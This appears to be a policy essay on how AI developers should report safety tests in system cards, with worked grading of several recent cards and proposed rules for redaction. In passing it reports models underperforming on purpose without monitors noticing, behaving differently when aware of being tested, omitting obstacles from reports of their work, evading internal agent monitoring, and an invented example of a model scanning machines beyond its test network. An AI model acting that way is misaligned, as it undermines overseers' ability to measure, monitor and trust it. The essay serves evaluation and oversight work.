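A success rate from few attempts is an estimate, so it needs a range. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak tests (attempts to trick the model into harmful answers). It also reports that Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on hateful image requests, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Reporting the number of attempts lets readers check such claims.

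The developer should also disclose which runs it discarded and how it treated unusual ones. When METR (2026) measured the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, it warned that the result depended heavily on how it chose to detect and treat such runs. Giving only one figure for a test like this would make the result seem much more certain than it is. If such a choice moves the result across a threshold, the card should report the result under each option.

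Comparisons can mislead even when every number is right. According to Zvi, Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. He thought the clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. A rule can prevent this by requiring the same comparison model throughout, normally the developer's last model with a full card. The developer could add other models but could not omit the required one from measures where it beats the new model.

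### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness means that a model shows signs of knowing it is being tested. For example, it may write in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. The signs can also be hidden in the model's internal activity, where researchers can sometimes find them with interpretability tools.

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested, or refused to answer, in about 13% of cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic said it could not rule out that awareness had lowered the model's deception rate in tests. OpenAI has also written that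 awareness has affected the results of behavioral tests.

The two newest reports suggest that evaluation awareness is growing. OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In Zvi's view, GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without putting it into words. He describes awareness in Gemini 4 Argon as "much higher", with mixed evidence on how much it affected the results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

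Google had good reason to put it there, because awareness of being tested can distort tests of dangerous skills as well as behaviour. A model that recognizes a weapons test might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without its monitors noticing, in tests that pushed the model to evade them. This does not show that Astra sandbagged in any real safety test, but it makes a clean monitoring record weak evidence that the model didn't.

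Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, a post on the Alignment Forum, used a language model to judge what kind of situation Gemini thought it was in. Gemini avoided unethical actions when it reasoned that the scenario was a trap but, as the title suggests, other suspicions can go with worse behaviour. A model that takes a scenario for fiction might see no harm in breaking the rules. Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that the true rate of bad behaviour is always higher than the measured rate.

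The rate at which models voice awareness of being tested is hard to interpret too. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found GPT-5.6 Sol voicing awareness in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may mention them less often. Anthropic had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes the company as saying that the model voiced awareness less than Opus 4.5 but could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

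A card should therefore report four things about awareness:

1. How the developer looked for it, whether by reading the model's reasoning, examining its internal activity or both.
2. How often it appeared in each important test.
3. The results for runs with and without signs of it.
4. What happened when the developer made the test more realistic or suppressed the signals, if it tried.

The split in point 3 can change a headline figure. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 6 of 100 test runs and shows awareness of being tested in 40 of the 100. If all six violations come from the other 60 runs, the rate in those runs is 10%, compared with 6% overall. If real customers' requests look more like those 60 runs, 10% is the better estimate.

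Leaving out such figures makes the main results look more reliable than they are. Developers might object that the figures are too unreliable to publish and that a low one could falsely reassure people, but publishing the method as well is a better answer than omitting them. OpenAI's experience shows why the method is necessary. Six days after releasing Astra, it revised the card to stress that it had measured only the awareness that the model voiced in its reasoning. It also separated two behaviours that readers could confuse: reasoning about how a test will score or monitor an answer, and acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test.

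### Safeguards, outside testers and known failures

Developers test safeguards both on the model alone and on the whole product, and the card needs both sets of results. OpenAI ran its Astra jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the product's classifiers and other protections. This shows how much the product depends on those protections. Tests of the whole product show what an ordinary customer would encounter. If a card reported only whole-product tests, a vetted customer who gets access with fewer restrictions would not learn from it how the model behaves without them.

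The tests should include attacks that the developer did not train the model to resist. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an automated attacker that it had not used to produce training data. A model that resists familiar attacks but not unfamiliar ones has mostly learned to recognize the familiar ones, and a single combined score would hide this.

METR's account of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol is close to what a system card should include about outside testers. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its coding software for tests. METR also disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Readers can tell from this that METR had unusually good access to the model but limited freedom to describe what it found.

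A card should give the same details for each outside tester, along with the number of working days. It should also give the tester's own conclusion, even where it differs from the developer's. OpenAI did this in the GPT-6.2 card with Sequitur Research's biology results. If the card had said only that OpenAI consulted outside experts, readers would not have known that OpenAI and Sequitur disagreed.

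Known failures are the most useful item for customers. OpenAI reported that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A company that lets the model run long tasks can respond by checking the work directly and relying less on the model's summary. OpenAI also disclosed that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen, and that it had changed how the models respond to high-risk requests as a result. By contrast, Google's 14-page model card for Argon gives customers too little to plan around. According to Zvi's summary, it lists general limitations such as hallucinations, plus occasional slowdowns and timeouts.

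Each entry should describe the behaviour, give its rate in tests, compare it with the previous model, and state whether the developer has fixed it. The list will never be complete. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that not seeing a failure does not prove that the model is reliable in other settings.

### The decision statement

A card can include all the items above and still not explain why the company released the model. Google's model card for Argon states that the results of its red-team tests "satisfied required launch thresholds", which did not reassure Zvi. The phrase would be true even if the model had barely passed, though Google may have had clear thresholds and a wide margin.

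The decision statement should quote the release rule and link each condition in it to a result in the card. It should record who decided and why, any dissent, and any condition attached to the approval. It should also state what would make the company's reasoning no longer hold, a requirement taken from the EU code, so that readers can later check whether that has happened.

These statements matter more as developers rely less on formulas. Zvi sees all the leading companies moving towards "holistic" assessment, in which staff run many tests and then judge the results as a whole. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. Outsiders cannot observe a company's culture, but they can compare its written reasons from one release to the next.

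### Rewriting a vague result

Suppose a developer writes in its system card, "We tested the model for autonomous cyberattacks. It did not reach the threshold." The table shows this statement rewritten as a compliant entry. The company, the test and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model breaks into a simulated company network without human help in at least 50% of attempts |
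| Version | The release checkpoint, with extra training to stop it refusing; no other changes |
| Task and tools | One network of 12 machines; a command line and standard scanning software; eight hours per attempt |
| Effort | Three engineers improved the prompts and tools for four days on a separate practice network |
| Human comparison | 4 of 8 professional security testers succeeded with the same tools and time |
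| Result | 3 successes in 10 attempts (30%; 95% confidence interval 7% to 65%, exact method); no discarded runs |
| Evaluation awareness | Voiced in 4 attempts, of which 1 succeeded; not voiced in 6, of which 2 succeeded |
| Safeguards | With the product's safeguards on, 0 successes in 10 attempts (0% to 31%) |
| Outside testers | None for this test |
| Known failures | In one attempt the model also scanned machines outside the test network; not yet fixed |
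| Finding | Cannot rule out that the model reaches the threshold |
| Decision | Our framework allows release in this case only with the safeguards required above the threshold. The safety committee approved the release by four votes to one; the dissenting member wanted 40 attempts first |

The conclusion changes from "did not reach" to "cannot rule out" because of the confidence interval. The model succeeded in 30% of its ten attempts, but ten attempts are too few to show that its true success rate is below the 50% threshold. A model that succeeded exactly half the time would have three or fewer successes in ten attempts about 17% of the time. If the developer tested six such models in this way, it would probably report at least one as safely below the threshold.

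The ends of the interval come from the same reasoning. There is only a 2.5% chance that a model with a true success rate of 65.2% would succeed three times or fewer in ten, or that one with a true rate of 6.7% would succeed three times or more. The interval contains the rates between those two, which are reasonably compatible with the result. Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. The Wilson interval, another common method, also includes 50% but runs from 11% to 60%, so the card should name the method.

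More attempts could settle the question. With 12 successes in 40 attempts, the success rate would still be 30%, but the exact interval would run from about 17% to 47%, and the developer could fairly report that the model did not reach the threshold on this test. The extra 30 attempts would take at most 240 hours, and the developer could run many of them at once.

This gives developers a reason to test properly, because a small test counts against a company that must report "cannot rule out" until the whole interval is below the line. If the company could report "not reached" whenever the average fell below the line, it would gain nothing from more attempts and would risk a worse result. The company's release rule determines what it must then do about an uncertain finding.

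The rest of the entry also affects how far the result can be trusted. The safeguards stopped all ten attacks, but ten attacks are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 31%. The awareness figures are too small to show any effect. The human success rate is also uncertain, because 4 successes among 8 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. The confidence interval covers only chance variation. It doesn't account for the possibility that three engineers missed the model's best approach in four days, or that real company networks are easier to break into than this one.

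### Published standards

Researchers and lawmakers have written several lists of what a safety report should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous skills, starting with chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results informed the company's decisions. Developers can follow it when writing a report, and outsiders can use it to decide whether a report contains enough detail to judge the tests. The paper also provides a three-page template and model answers, which weakens the argument that good reporting has to be long. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three developers' reports from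 the spring of 2025, before STREAM existed.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, cover test results of every kind, including capability scores that have nothing to do with safety. They reviewed 52 papers on testing practice and grouped the resulting items into five stages:

- design, including what the test is supposed to measure
- preparation, including scoring, comparison groups, and a group of items on contamination, gaming and awareness
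- execution, including records of each run
- later use and upkeep of the test
- reporting and publication

They also built a website that fills in as many of these items as it can from public sources and traces each score to a specific test, subset and scoring rule. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, refers to the accuracy that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measured on advanced problems in a 500-question version.

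The results show how little developers report without a requirement. Across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, 96.5% of reported results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, outsiders gave those settings 16.6% of the time and developers never did. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a score. Where several organizations measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. A reader who finds two different scores for one model therefore often cannot tell whether the tests differed or somebody made a mistake.

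The EU's Model Report and Anthropic's 2025 proposal for a transparency law both cover the whole release. The Model Report's contents range from a description of the model and its risks to the company's reasons for proceeding. Anthropic asked for much less, proposing a card that summarizes the company's tests, their results and the safeguards they made necessary.

Under all four, developers publish or file test results with some account of how they got them. STREAM and Evaluation Cards help readers check whether a score means what the developer claims, while the Model Report is strongest on why the company released the model. Anthropic's proposal covers the right topics, but the vague sentence in the example above would satisfy it because that sentence counts as a summary. A good public rule would take its questions about tests from STREAM, its item on awareness from Evaluation Cards and its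 decision statement from the EU code.

### Fixed lists and flexible duties

Critics of fixed lists argue that tests go out of date, and the Astra card shows how quickly this happens. OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them. It had already introduced harder tests of harmful requests for the same reason, and it was replacing two tests for Critical biological risks. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace the measures a threshold uses as well as adjust its value.

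They also worry that developers will write to the checklist. A company that knows the required questions can give the least informative true answer to each, and one that knows the tests in advance can train its models to pass them. Secret tests help with the second problem. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organizations, in which outsiders test one of its smaller models on confidential benchmarks. The trial's cryptographic design prevents Google from using the tests to improve the model's scores beforehand. A rule requiring published tests would work against this kind of arrangement.

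Reuel and colleagues object on more practical grounds that long forms duplicate work developers already do for their cards, and that few people have adopted such forms. They therefore call their own standard "permissive", meaning that evaluators can leave some fields blank. This suits a research database, where a partial record is better than none. In a legal rule, it would let each company leave out its most awkward answers, and Reuel and colleagues' own figures suggest that many would.

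Most of these objections concern lists of tests, but a question such as "How many attempts did the model make?" stays useful from one model to the next. The rule can require developers to answer each question but let them choose the tests, change them when they stop being useful, and keep them secret where necessary.

The developer should be able to answer "we did not do this" and explain why, as in the invented entry with no outside testers, but should not be able to leave the answer blank. This rule avoids forcing companies to run pointless tests. It also makes it harder to satisfy the checklist with superficial work, because a company that wants to hide a weak test still has to describe it, and a false description could bring legal trouble. Even a dull answer such as "3 of 10 attempts, one engineer, two hours" gives the reader a good deal of information.

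If companies can choose their own tests, one could replace a test just when its scores become embarrassing. The rule should therefore require a developer that changes a test to publish results from the old and new versions on the same model. OpenAI did something similar in September, when it updated some of its alignment tests and published GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. If a test is no longer useful because every model passes it, running it one last time takes little extra work.

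The questions will need revising too, though less often. A list written in 2023 would probably have left out evaluation awareness, which now affects how much readers can trust many of the other answers. California already reviews its definition of a frontier model every year, and it could review the list of questions at the same time. Changes should apply only to models whose developers fix the final checkpoint at least 90 days later, so that nobody has to redo finished tests to answer a new question.

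## Judging whether a published card is adequate

No law yet requires a developer to cover all nine of those items, so anyone judging a published card has to work from what the company chose to include. The fairest standard is the company's own safety framework, since the company can hardly object to thresholds it set itself. An outsider without access to the model can compare the card with the framework in an afternoon and check whether the card gives evidence for each conclusion, though this won't show whether the evidence is false.

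### A procedure for one afternoon

1. Save copies of the card and of the safety framework in force on the release date (20 minutes).
2. List every threshold in the framework, one to a line (30 minutes).
3. Find each threshold in the card, copy the company's finding word for word, and mark it as reached, not reached, cannot rule out, or missing (45 minutes).
4. Look for a result behind each finding and ask whether it supports the finding (90 minutes).
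5. Open every document the card relies on, and note whether it is public and when it appeared (30 minutes).
6. Give each category of danger a grade (15 minutes).

The reader needs saved copies of the card and the framework because both can change. Zvi noticed that OpenAI edited the self-improvement section of its GPT-6.2 card on launch day. In his paraphrase, "this is coming" became "this might someday happen". The reader also needs to check the framework again a month later, because SB 53 allows 30 days for publishing a change.

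Readers can skip to the parts of a long card that they need. According to its contents list, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra starts its thresholds on page 71, after sections on health, hallucinations and alignment. The thresholds come much earlier in the GPT-6.2 card. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, found the biological tests on pages 7 to 22, which a reader can get through in an hour.

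The fourth step takes the most time. The reader can first quickly check whether a sentence would still be true if the model had done badly. "We evaluated the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks" would be true either way, so it is not evidence of how the model did. The reader then compares the result with the wording of the threshold, since a good test may measure a skill that has little to do with the one the threshold describes. Findings of "not reached" deserve the most attention because they let the company avoid adding stronger safeguards, and they can result from a weak test as easily as from a weak model.

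A category is adequate if every threshold in it has a finding and a result that lets the reader weigh the finding, all in documents that were public on release day. It is partial if every threshold has a finding but the support for at least one finding is missing, unclear or unpublished. It is inadequate if any threshold has no finding. A card can earn the top grade even if the reader rejects its conclusion, because the grade measures whether the reader can judge the conclusion.

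### GPT-6.2, threshold by threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers two models, Astra and the lighter Sol. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three categories. The card uses the same names, so the worksheet has six lines.

| Threshold | OpenAI's finding | Evidence to weigh | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Both models reach it | Scores slightly below GPT-6 Astra's | None that affects the finding |
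| Biological and chemical, Critical | Not reached; OpenAI is preparing for a model that crosses it | Small gains in OpenAI's tests; outside testers disagree | How close is the model? |
| Cybersecurity, High | Both reach it, since they reach Critical | As for Critical | None |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Both models reach it | OpenAI's tests and two outside evaluations | None that affects the finding |
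| Self-improvement, High | Astra reaches it, Sol does not | Five named tests | What separates Sol from Astra? |
| Self-improvement, Critical | The contents list has no heading for tests of this level | None under a heading of its own | Does the text contain a finding? |

The cyber finding shows why readers have to check the threshold's wording. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI tested the models on flaws in the Chrome browser and V8, its JavaScript engine. Astra got the target to run code of the attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 50.5% for Sol and 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Security researchers had disclosed those flaws between June and August 2026, but the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in well-protected systems, so the percentages alone cannot show whether a model reached it.

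A test by the firm Irregular bears more directly on the threshold. Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. The reader has little reason to dispute OpenAI's finding of Critical, even though these failures could suggest that the models fall short of it, because that finding brings stricter safeguards.

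The evaluators also disagreed about how much Astra had improved. Zvi reports that Irregular found no gain over GPT-6 Astra, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, placed the new model at the frontier. GPT-6 Astra had already reached Critical, so their disagreement doesn't change the finding.

AISI later supplied a check that readers did not have on release day. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building, without planting a route for the attacker. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without its public safeguards, succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which fits its High cybersecurity rating in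 OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*. AISI's wrong prediction is also a reason to be cautious about findings of "not reached", since the people who built the test misjudged what the next models could do.

In biology, the size of the improvement matters because a large enough gain would put the model over the Critical threshold. OpenAI's and Sequitur Research's tests give conflicting evidence on this, and two leading experts thought GPT-6.2 Astra was weak overall at coming up with threats. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the figures behind its mixed verdict. The model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' 21.6%, but it did worse than its predecessor on two other tests.

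These figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's because SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, while OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its biological tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also included tests that it labels exploratory. For one of them, according to Turner, it collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses each experiment would support. The test's strength is that the model could not have read the answers anywhere, but 21 results is a small sample, and OpenAI did not design the test to determine whether the model had reached a threshold. Such results are weak evidence either way.

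The biology section is still adequate, because Sequitur's contrary result is in the card.

The self-improvement section is weaker. Sol came within three percentage points of Astra on the Chrome test, and Zvi found a very small gap between them on OpenAI's version of a general capabilities index, although other tests showed substantial differences. Yet OpenAI rated Astra High and Sol below High, so Sol has fewer safeguards. One of the five tests requires the model to write a small, fast program for an OpenAI chip, and another requires it to improve an already trained model within a fixed budget. To check Sol's rating, a reader needs to know what score on such tests would have made it High. Zvi thought the tests were good enough only when combined with staff's experience of using the models, which outsiders cannot see.

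### Four cards compared

The table applies the same steps to four cards. The grades for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon apply to the findings as each company states them in its summary, where most readers will stop reading.

| Card | Categories in the framework | Finding | Other documents needed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (April 16, 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, deceptive alignment | None | Two promised reports, neither yet public | Inadequate |
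| Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, AI research, misalignment | No more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 | The Fable 5 card, public | Partial |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Cannot rule out that it is "approaching" three thresholds | A 217-page report, public | Partial |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November 17, 2026) | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, self-improvement | Reached or not, for each model | Outside testers' reports, one of them 15 days later | Adequate on biology and cybersecurity; partial at best on self-improvement |

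The first Gemini 2.5 Pro card gave no results on dangerous capabilities. Google instead promised a report "coming soon" and a later technical report, so anyone carrying out the fifth step the day the card came out would have been unable to open either document. The card would also have fallen short of SB 53's rule on summarizing results, had the law applied then. The May edition would probably have earned a good grade if Google had published it with the model.

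Google's two Argon documents suit different readers. A customer can read the 14-page one in half an hour, and it includes the finding that Google cannot rule out several thresholds. The longer report contains the evidence, along with added assessments of how far Google has automated its own AI research and of the risk of losing control of its models. This is a large improvement on April 2025. Argon's grade is only partial because the term "approaching" is ambiguous and the comparison models shift.

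The summary of the Argon report also contains at least one vague claim. According to thezvi, Google wrote that the model resisted prompt injections "in most test scenarios". "Most" could mean 55% or 99%, and a company that lets the model read its email would need very different precautions in each case. The reader has to find the figure in the body of the report and see which attacks Google tried. The date also needs care, because Google DeepMind lists the Argon card as "updated" on October 13, two weeks after the announcement.

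The model version a card reports can also change its grade. SecureBio tested Astra on requests for help in evading DNA synthesis screening, the checks that DNA makers run on orders to catch dangerous sequences. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of the requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout. A card that gave only the final figure would be accurate, but it would omit that the model's own refusals had almost vanished a few weeks before launch and that an outside tester had caught the problem.

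### Findings that rest on another card

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 bases much of its risk assessment on a different model, Fable 5. Anthropic states in the summary that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, that it assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. The company used similar reasoning earlier in its cards for Claude Opus 4.8 in May and Claude Sonnet 5 in June, arguing that neither model advanced its capability frontier.

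The argument is sound in outline and resembles the EU code's test for "similarly safe or safer" models. It depends on three things that a reader can check:

- The word "overall" can hide a gain in one dangerous skill, so the reader should compare the two models category by category.
- The stronger model must have gone to a similar public. Anthropic compared Sonnet 5 with its Opus and Mythos classes, and Mythos models go only to vetted users, so an assessment that justified a limited release of Mythos does not by itself justify an open release of Sonnet.
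- The earlier assessment must itself hold up, since any mistake in it passes to every card that relies on it.

Small increases in risk from one model to the next can add up, so a reader should look for an absolute measure of risk alongside any comparison with earlier models. For example, Anthropic described Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

A card loses little by referring readers to an older card for background details. Google DeepMind built Gemini 3.7 Flash on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the newer model's card refers readers to the older one for details of hardware, software and the processing of training data. If a reference like this replaced a result on a threshold, readers would have only the old model's score for a model that may behave differently.

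A reference can also point to a document that has not been published yet. Anthropic published its Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, five days after the model's release, and added the links to the card that day. A reader grading the card at launch would have had to mark the report as unpublished.

### Why page counts mislead

A card's length is a poor sign of its seriousness, though journalists and commentators often cite it as one. The best evidence for this comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, which compared seven companies' safety reporting in July 2025. For each company's leading model, it looked for tests in four categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, and scheming or misalignment. It rated the level of detail, counted the pages on each subject, and noted whether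 the company gave numbers, comparisons with humans or other models, and a classification under its framework.

| Model | Pages in the document | On frontier risks | On outside tests | Categories tested | Detail on cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (Opus and Sonnet) | 122 | 36 | 2 | 4 | High |
| o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 | 5 | 4 | Moderate |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
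| Gemini 2.5 Pro (later edition) | 17 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | High |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 | None listed | 2 | Minimal |
| GLM-4 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Grok 3 | No card found | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Google's 17-page card received the same rating for detail on cyberattacks as Anthropic's 122-page card, and a higher one than OpenAI's 31.5-page card. This was partly because Google published its tests and a 45-page paper separately, so a short card can work well if the documents behind it are public. DeepSeek's technical report for R1 was longer than Google's card but contained nothing on safety tests. OpenAI's card was about a quarter as long as Anthropic's but devoted two and a half times as many pages to outside testers.

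Length does help a reader judge a card when the coverage is very short. Meta's Llama 4 card has about one page on frontier risks. It names the cyber abilities Meta evaluated, such as automating attacks and finding security flaws, and mentions expert-designed tests and red-teaming for weapons, but gives no numbers for any of them. The institute found no tests of AI research or scheming. A reader following the procedure above has a list of activities but no results to weigh. This gap is more serious for Llama 4 than for most models because Meta let people download it, and a company cannot add a filter to copies it no longer controls.

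Cards have since grown quickly. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 was 122 pages and its card for Opus 4.5 was 150, according to dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). The Opus 4.6 card was 212 pages, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026). The Opus 4.7 card, from April 2026, was 232 pages, according to AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, 90% longer than the Claude 4 card from less than a year earlier. The Opus 4.7 card also covers general capability benchmarks and model welfare, which may interest many readers but do not help them check a threshold.

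The same is true of some additions to shorter cards. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote that it had included more essential information than in earlier cards, and mentioned training data, distribution and intended uses. These all help a developer choose a model, but a reader judging the release would learn more from one line giving the score at which Google would have declared a threshold reached.

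The number of thresholds that have a supporting result is a better summary of a card than its page count. It takes longer to produce, but it falls when a company drops a test and doesn't change when the company adds a chapter on something else.

### Conclusions that go further than the tests

The institute recorded what companies reported and how fully, but did not judge whether the results justified the conclusions. A card can score well on detail and still claim too much. *GPT-6 Astra*, published on LessWrong, makes this complaint about OpenAI's card for the model. It objects to claims that the model lacked certain abilities, including steganography (hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text). Tests that fail to bring out a skill are weak evidence that a model lacks it, and weaker still for Astra, because OpenAI found that it could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing.

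The commentator also thought OpenAI had taken some of Astra's better behaviour as good news when it could be a warning sign. If a card reports better behaviour but gives no separate results for runs in which the model showed no signs of knowing it was being tested, the reader should record the better score but treat the claim of better alignment as unsupported.

In the same post, the commentator ranks OpenAI's main claims by how credible they seemed. The two ranked highest are that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold and that its behaviour had become harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A company has little reason to invent findings that count against a model it is selling, so an outsider short of time can reasonably accept such admissions and concentrate on checking the reassuring claims.

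### Limits of the grades

The procedure favors companies that promise less. A company whose framework has two vague thresholds can earn a good grade with two vague findings, while a rival with ten precise thresholds may lose marks on one of them. Readers comparing companies should therefore add any of the institute's four categories that a framework omits and mark each one "not tracked". These entries would appear beside the company's grade without lowering it. For a developer with no framework, the four categories can serve as the whole list.

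Two careful readers may disagree, most often over whether a result supports a finding. It helps if they grade separately, compare their worksheets, and publish the lines on which they differ. Before publishing, they should send the draft to the company, because a result they marked as missing may be on a page they overlooked. A few days is enough time for the company to point to it. If the company replies that it has the result but has not published it, the grade should not change.

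New evidence will keep appearing after a card is first graded. SecureBio published its account of GPT-6.2 Astra on December 2, too late for a customer deciding in November. A reader should therefore keep the launch-day grade, since it reflects the information people had when they chose whether to use the model, and add later findings with their dates.

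## Withholding sensitive results and having outsiders check them

A reader who grades a system card can mark a result as missing but usually cannot tell whether the developer left it out because it would help an attacker or because it made the model look bad. Only someone who has seen the full text can tell which reason applies.

### Good reasons and how companies can misuse them

Developers who test for biological risk collect laboratory questions that the model answered correctly and prompts that got past its safeguards. Publishing either could help someone make a weapon, but publishing the scores is rarely as dangerous. SecureBio published GPT-6.2 Astra's virology score next to the human experts' score, and neither number would help anyone grow a virus. A company that withholds a score for public safety should have to explain how an attacker could use it.

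If a system card shows that a filter misses most requests of one kind, attackers learn which requests to try. The company can reasonably withhold that rate until it has fixed the filter, but not afterwards. SecureBio, for example, published the early Astra variant's low refusal rate on DNA screening only after OpenAI had supplied a better variant.

Companies also have to protect their own systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. Changing one setting caused the system to mislabel an agent's traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to cover it. The details of such a flaw belong in a confidential report until the company fixes it. But a company that had assured the public that its monitoring worked could also cite security to hide the broader fact that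 the monitoring had failed.

Trade secrecy is the easiest reason for withholding information to stretch. Competitors could learn from a description of a company's training methods, so a card can leave those out. But several items that a card should contain, such as the effort put into elicitation and the runs discarded, also reveal something about how the company works, and a company with a weak test could call all of them proprietary. California generally treats information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company could even argue that a bad test result qualifies, since customers would pay less if they knew about it. A court might reject that argument, but a publication rule should state that a safety result is never a trade secret.

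### What SB 53 and the EU code allow

SB 53 lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. These rules are sensible, but the developer decides what is necessary, and the law does not provide for anyone to routinely compare the two versions.

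The rules also don't cover material that the developer never put in the report. A developer with something to hide can write a shorter summary, as in the made-up minimal report above, which contains no redactions. A fixed list of required items prevents this, because the developer must fill in each item or mark it as withheld.

Under the EU code, the AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, while the public summary can omit material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can therefore notice if a company has cut an embarrassing finding from its summary, but the public probably cannot, because the omission may leave no visible gap and the office must keep trade secrets confidential. The European Commission's powers to request information and access to models start on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview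 of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created a similar arrangement for audits. According to the bill summary on LegiPlex, it would have required developers to have a yearly independent audit, keep the unredacted report for as long as the model was available plus five years, and show it to the Attorney General on request.

### A rule for redactions

A workable rule would have five parts:

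1. The developer marks every redaction at the place where it removed the text and states roughly how much it removed.
2. It gives each redaction a category from a short fixed list: weapon or attack details, company security, trade secrets, test questions that it wants to reuse, or a legal duty.
3. It keeps the full text for as long as the model is available and for five years afterwards.
4. A named outsider reads both versions before publication and signs a statement in the card that the developer cut nothing for being embarrassing, or lists the redactions in dispute.
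5. The developer cannot withhold its finding on any threshold, the name of an outside tester, or a tester's disagreement with a finding.

The table applies the rule to four invented requests.

| What the developer wants to withhold | Category claimed | Outsider's view | What the card still includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve laboratory questions the model answered correctly | Weapon details | Accept | The number of questions, and the model's and experts' scores |
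| The success rate of a jailbreak that still works | Attack details | Accept until the developer fixes it | A note that a weakness exists and a date for publishing the rate |
| The number of people who worked on elicitation | Trade secret | Reject | "Two people, three days" |
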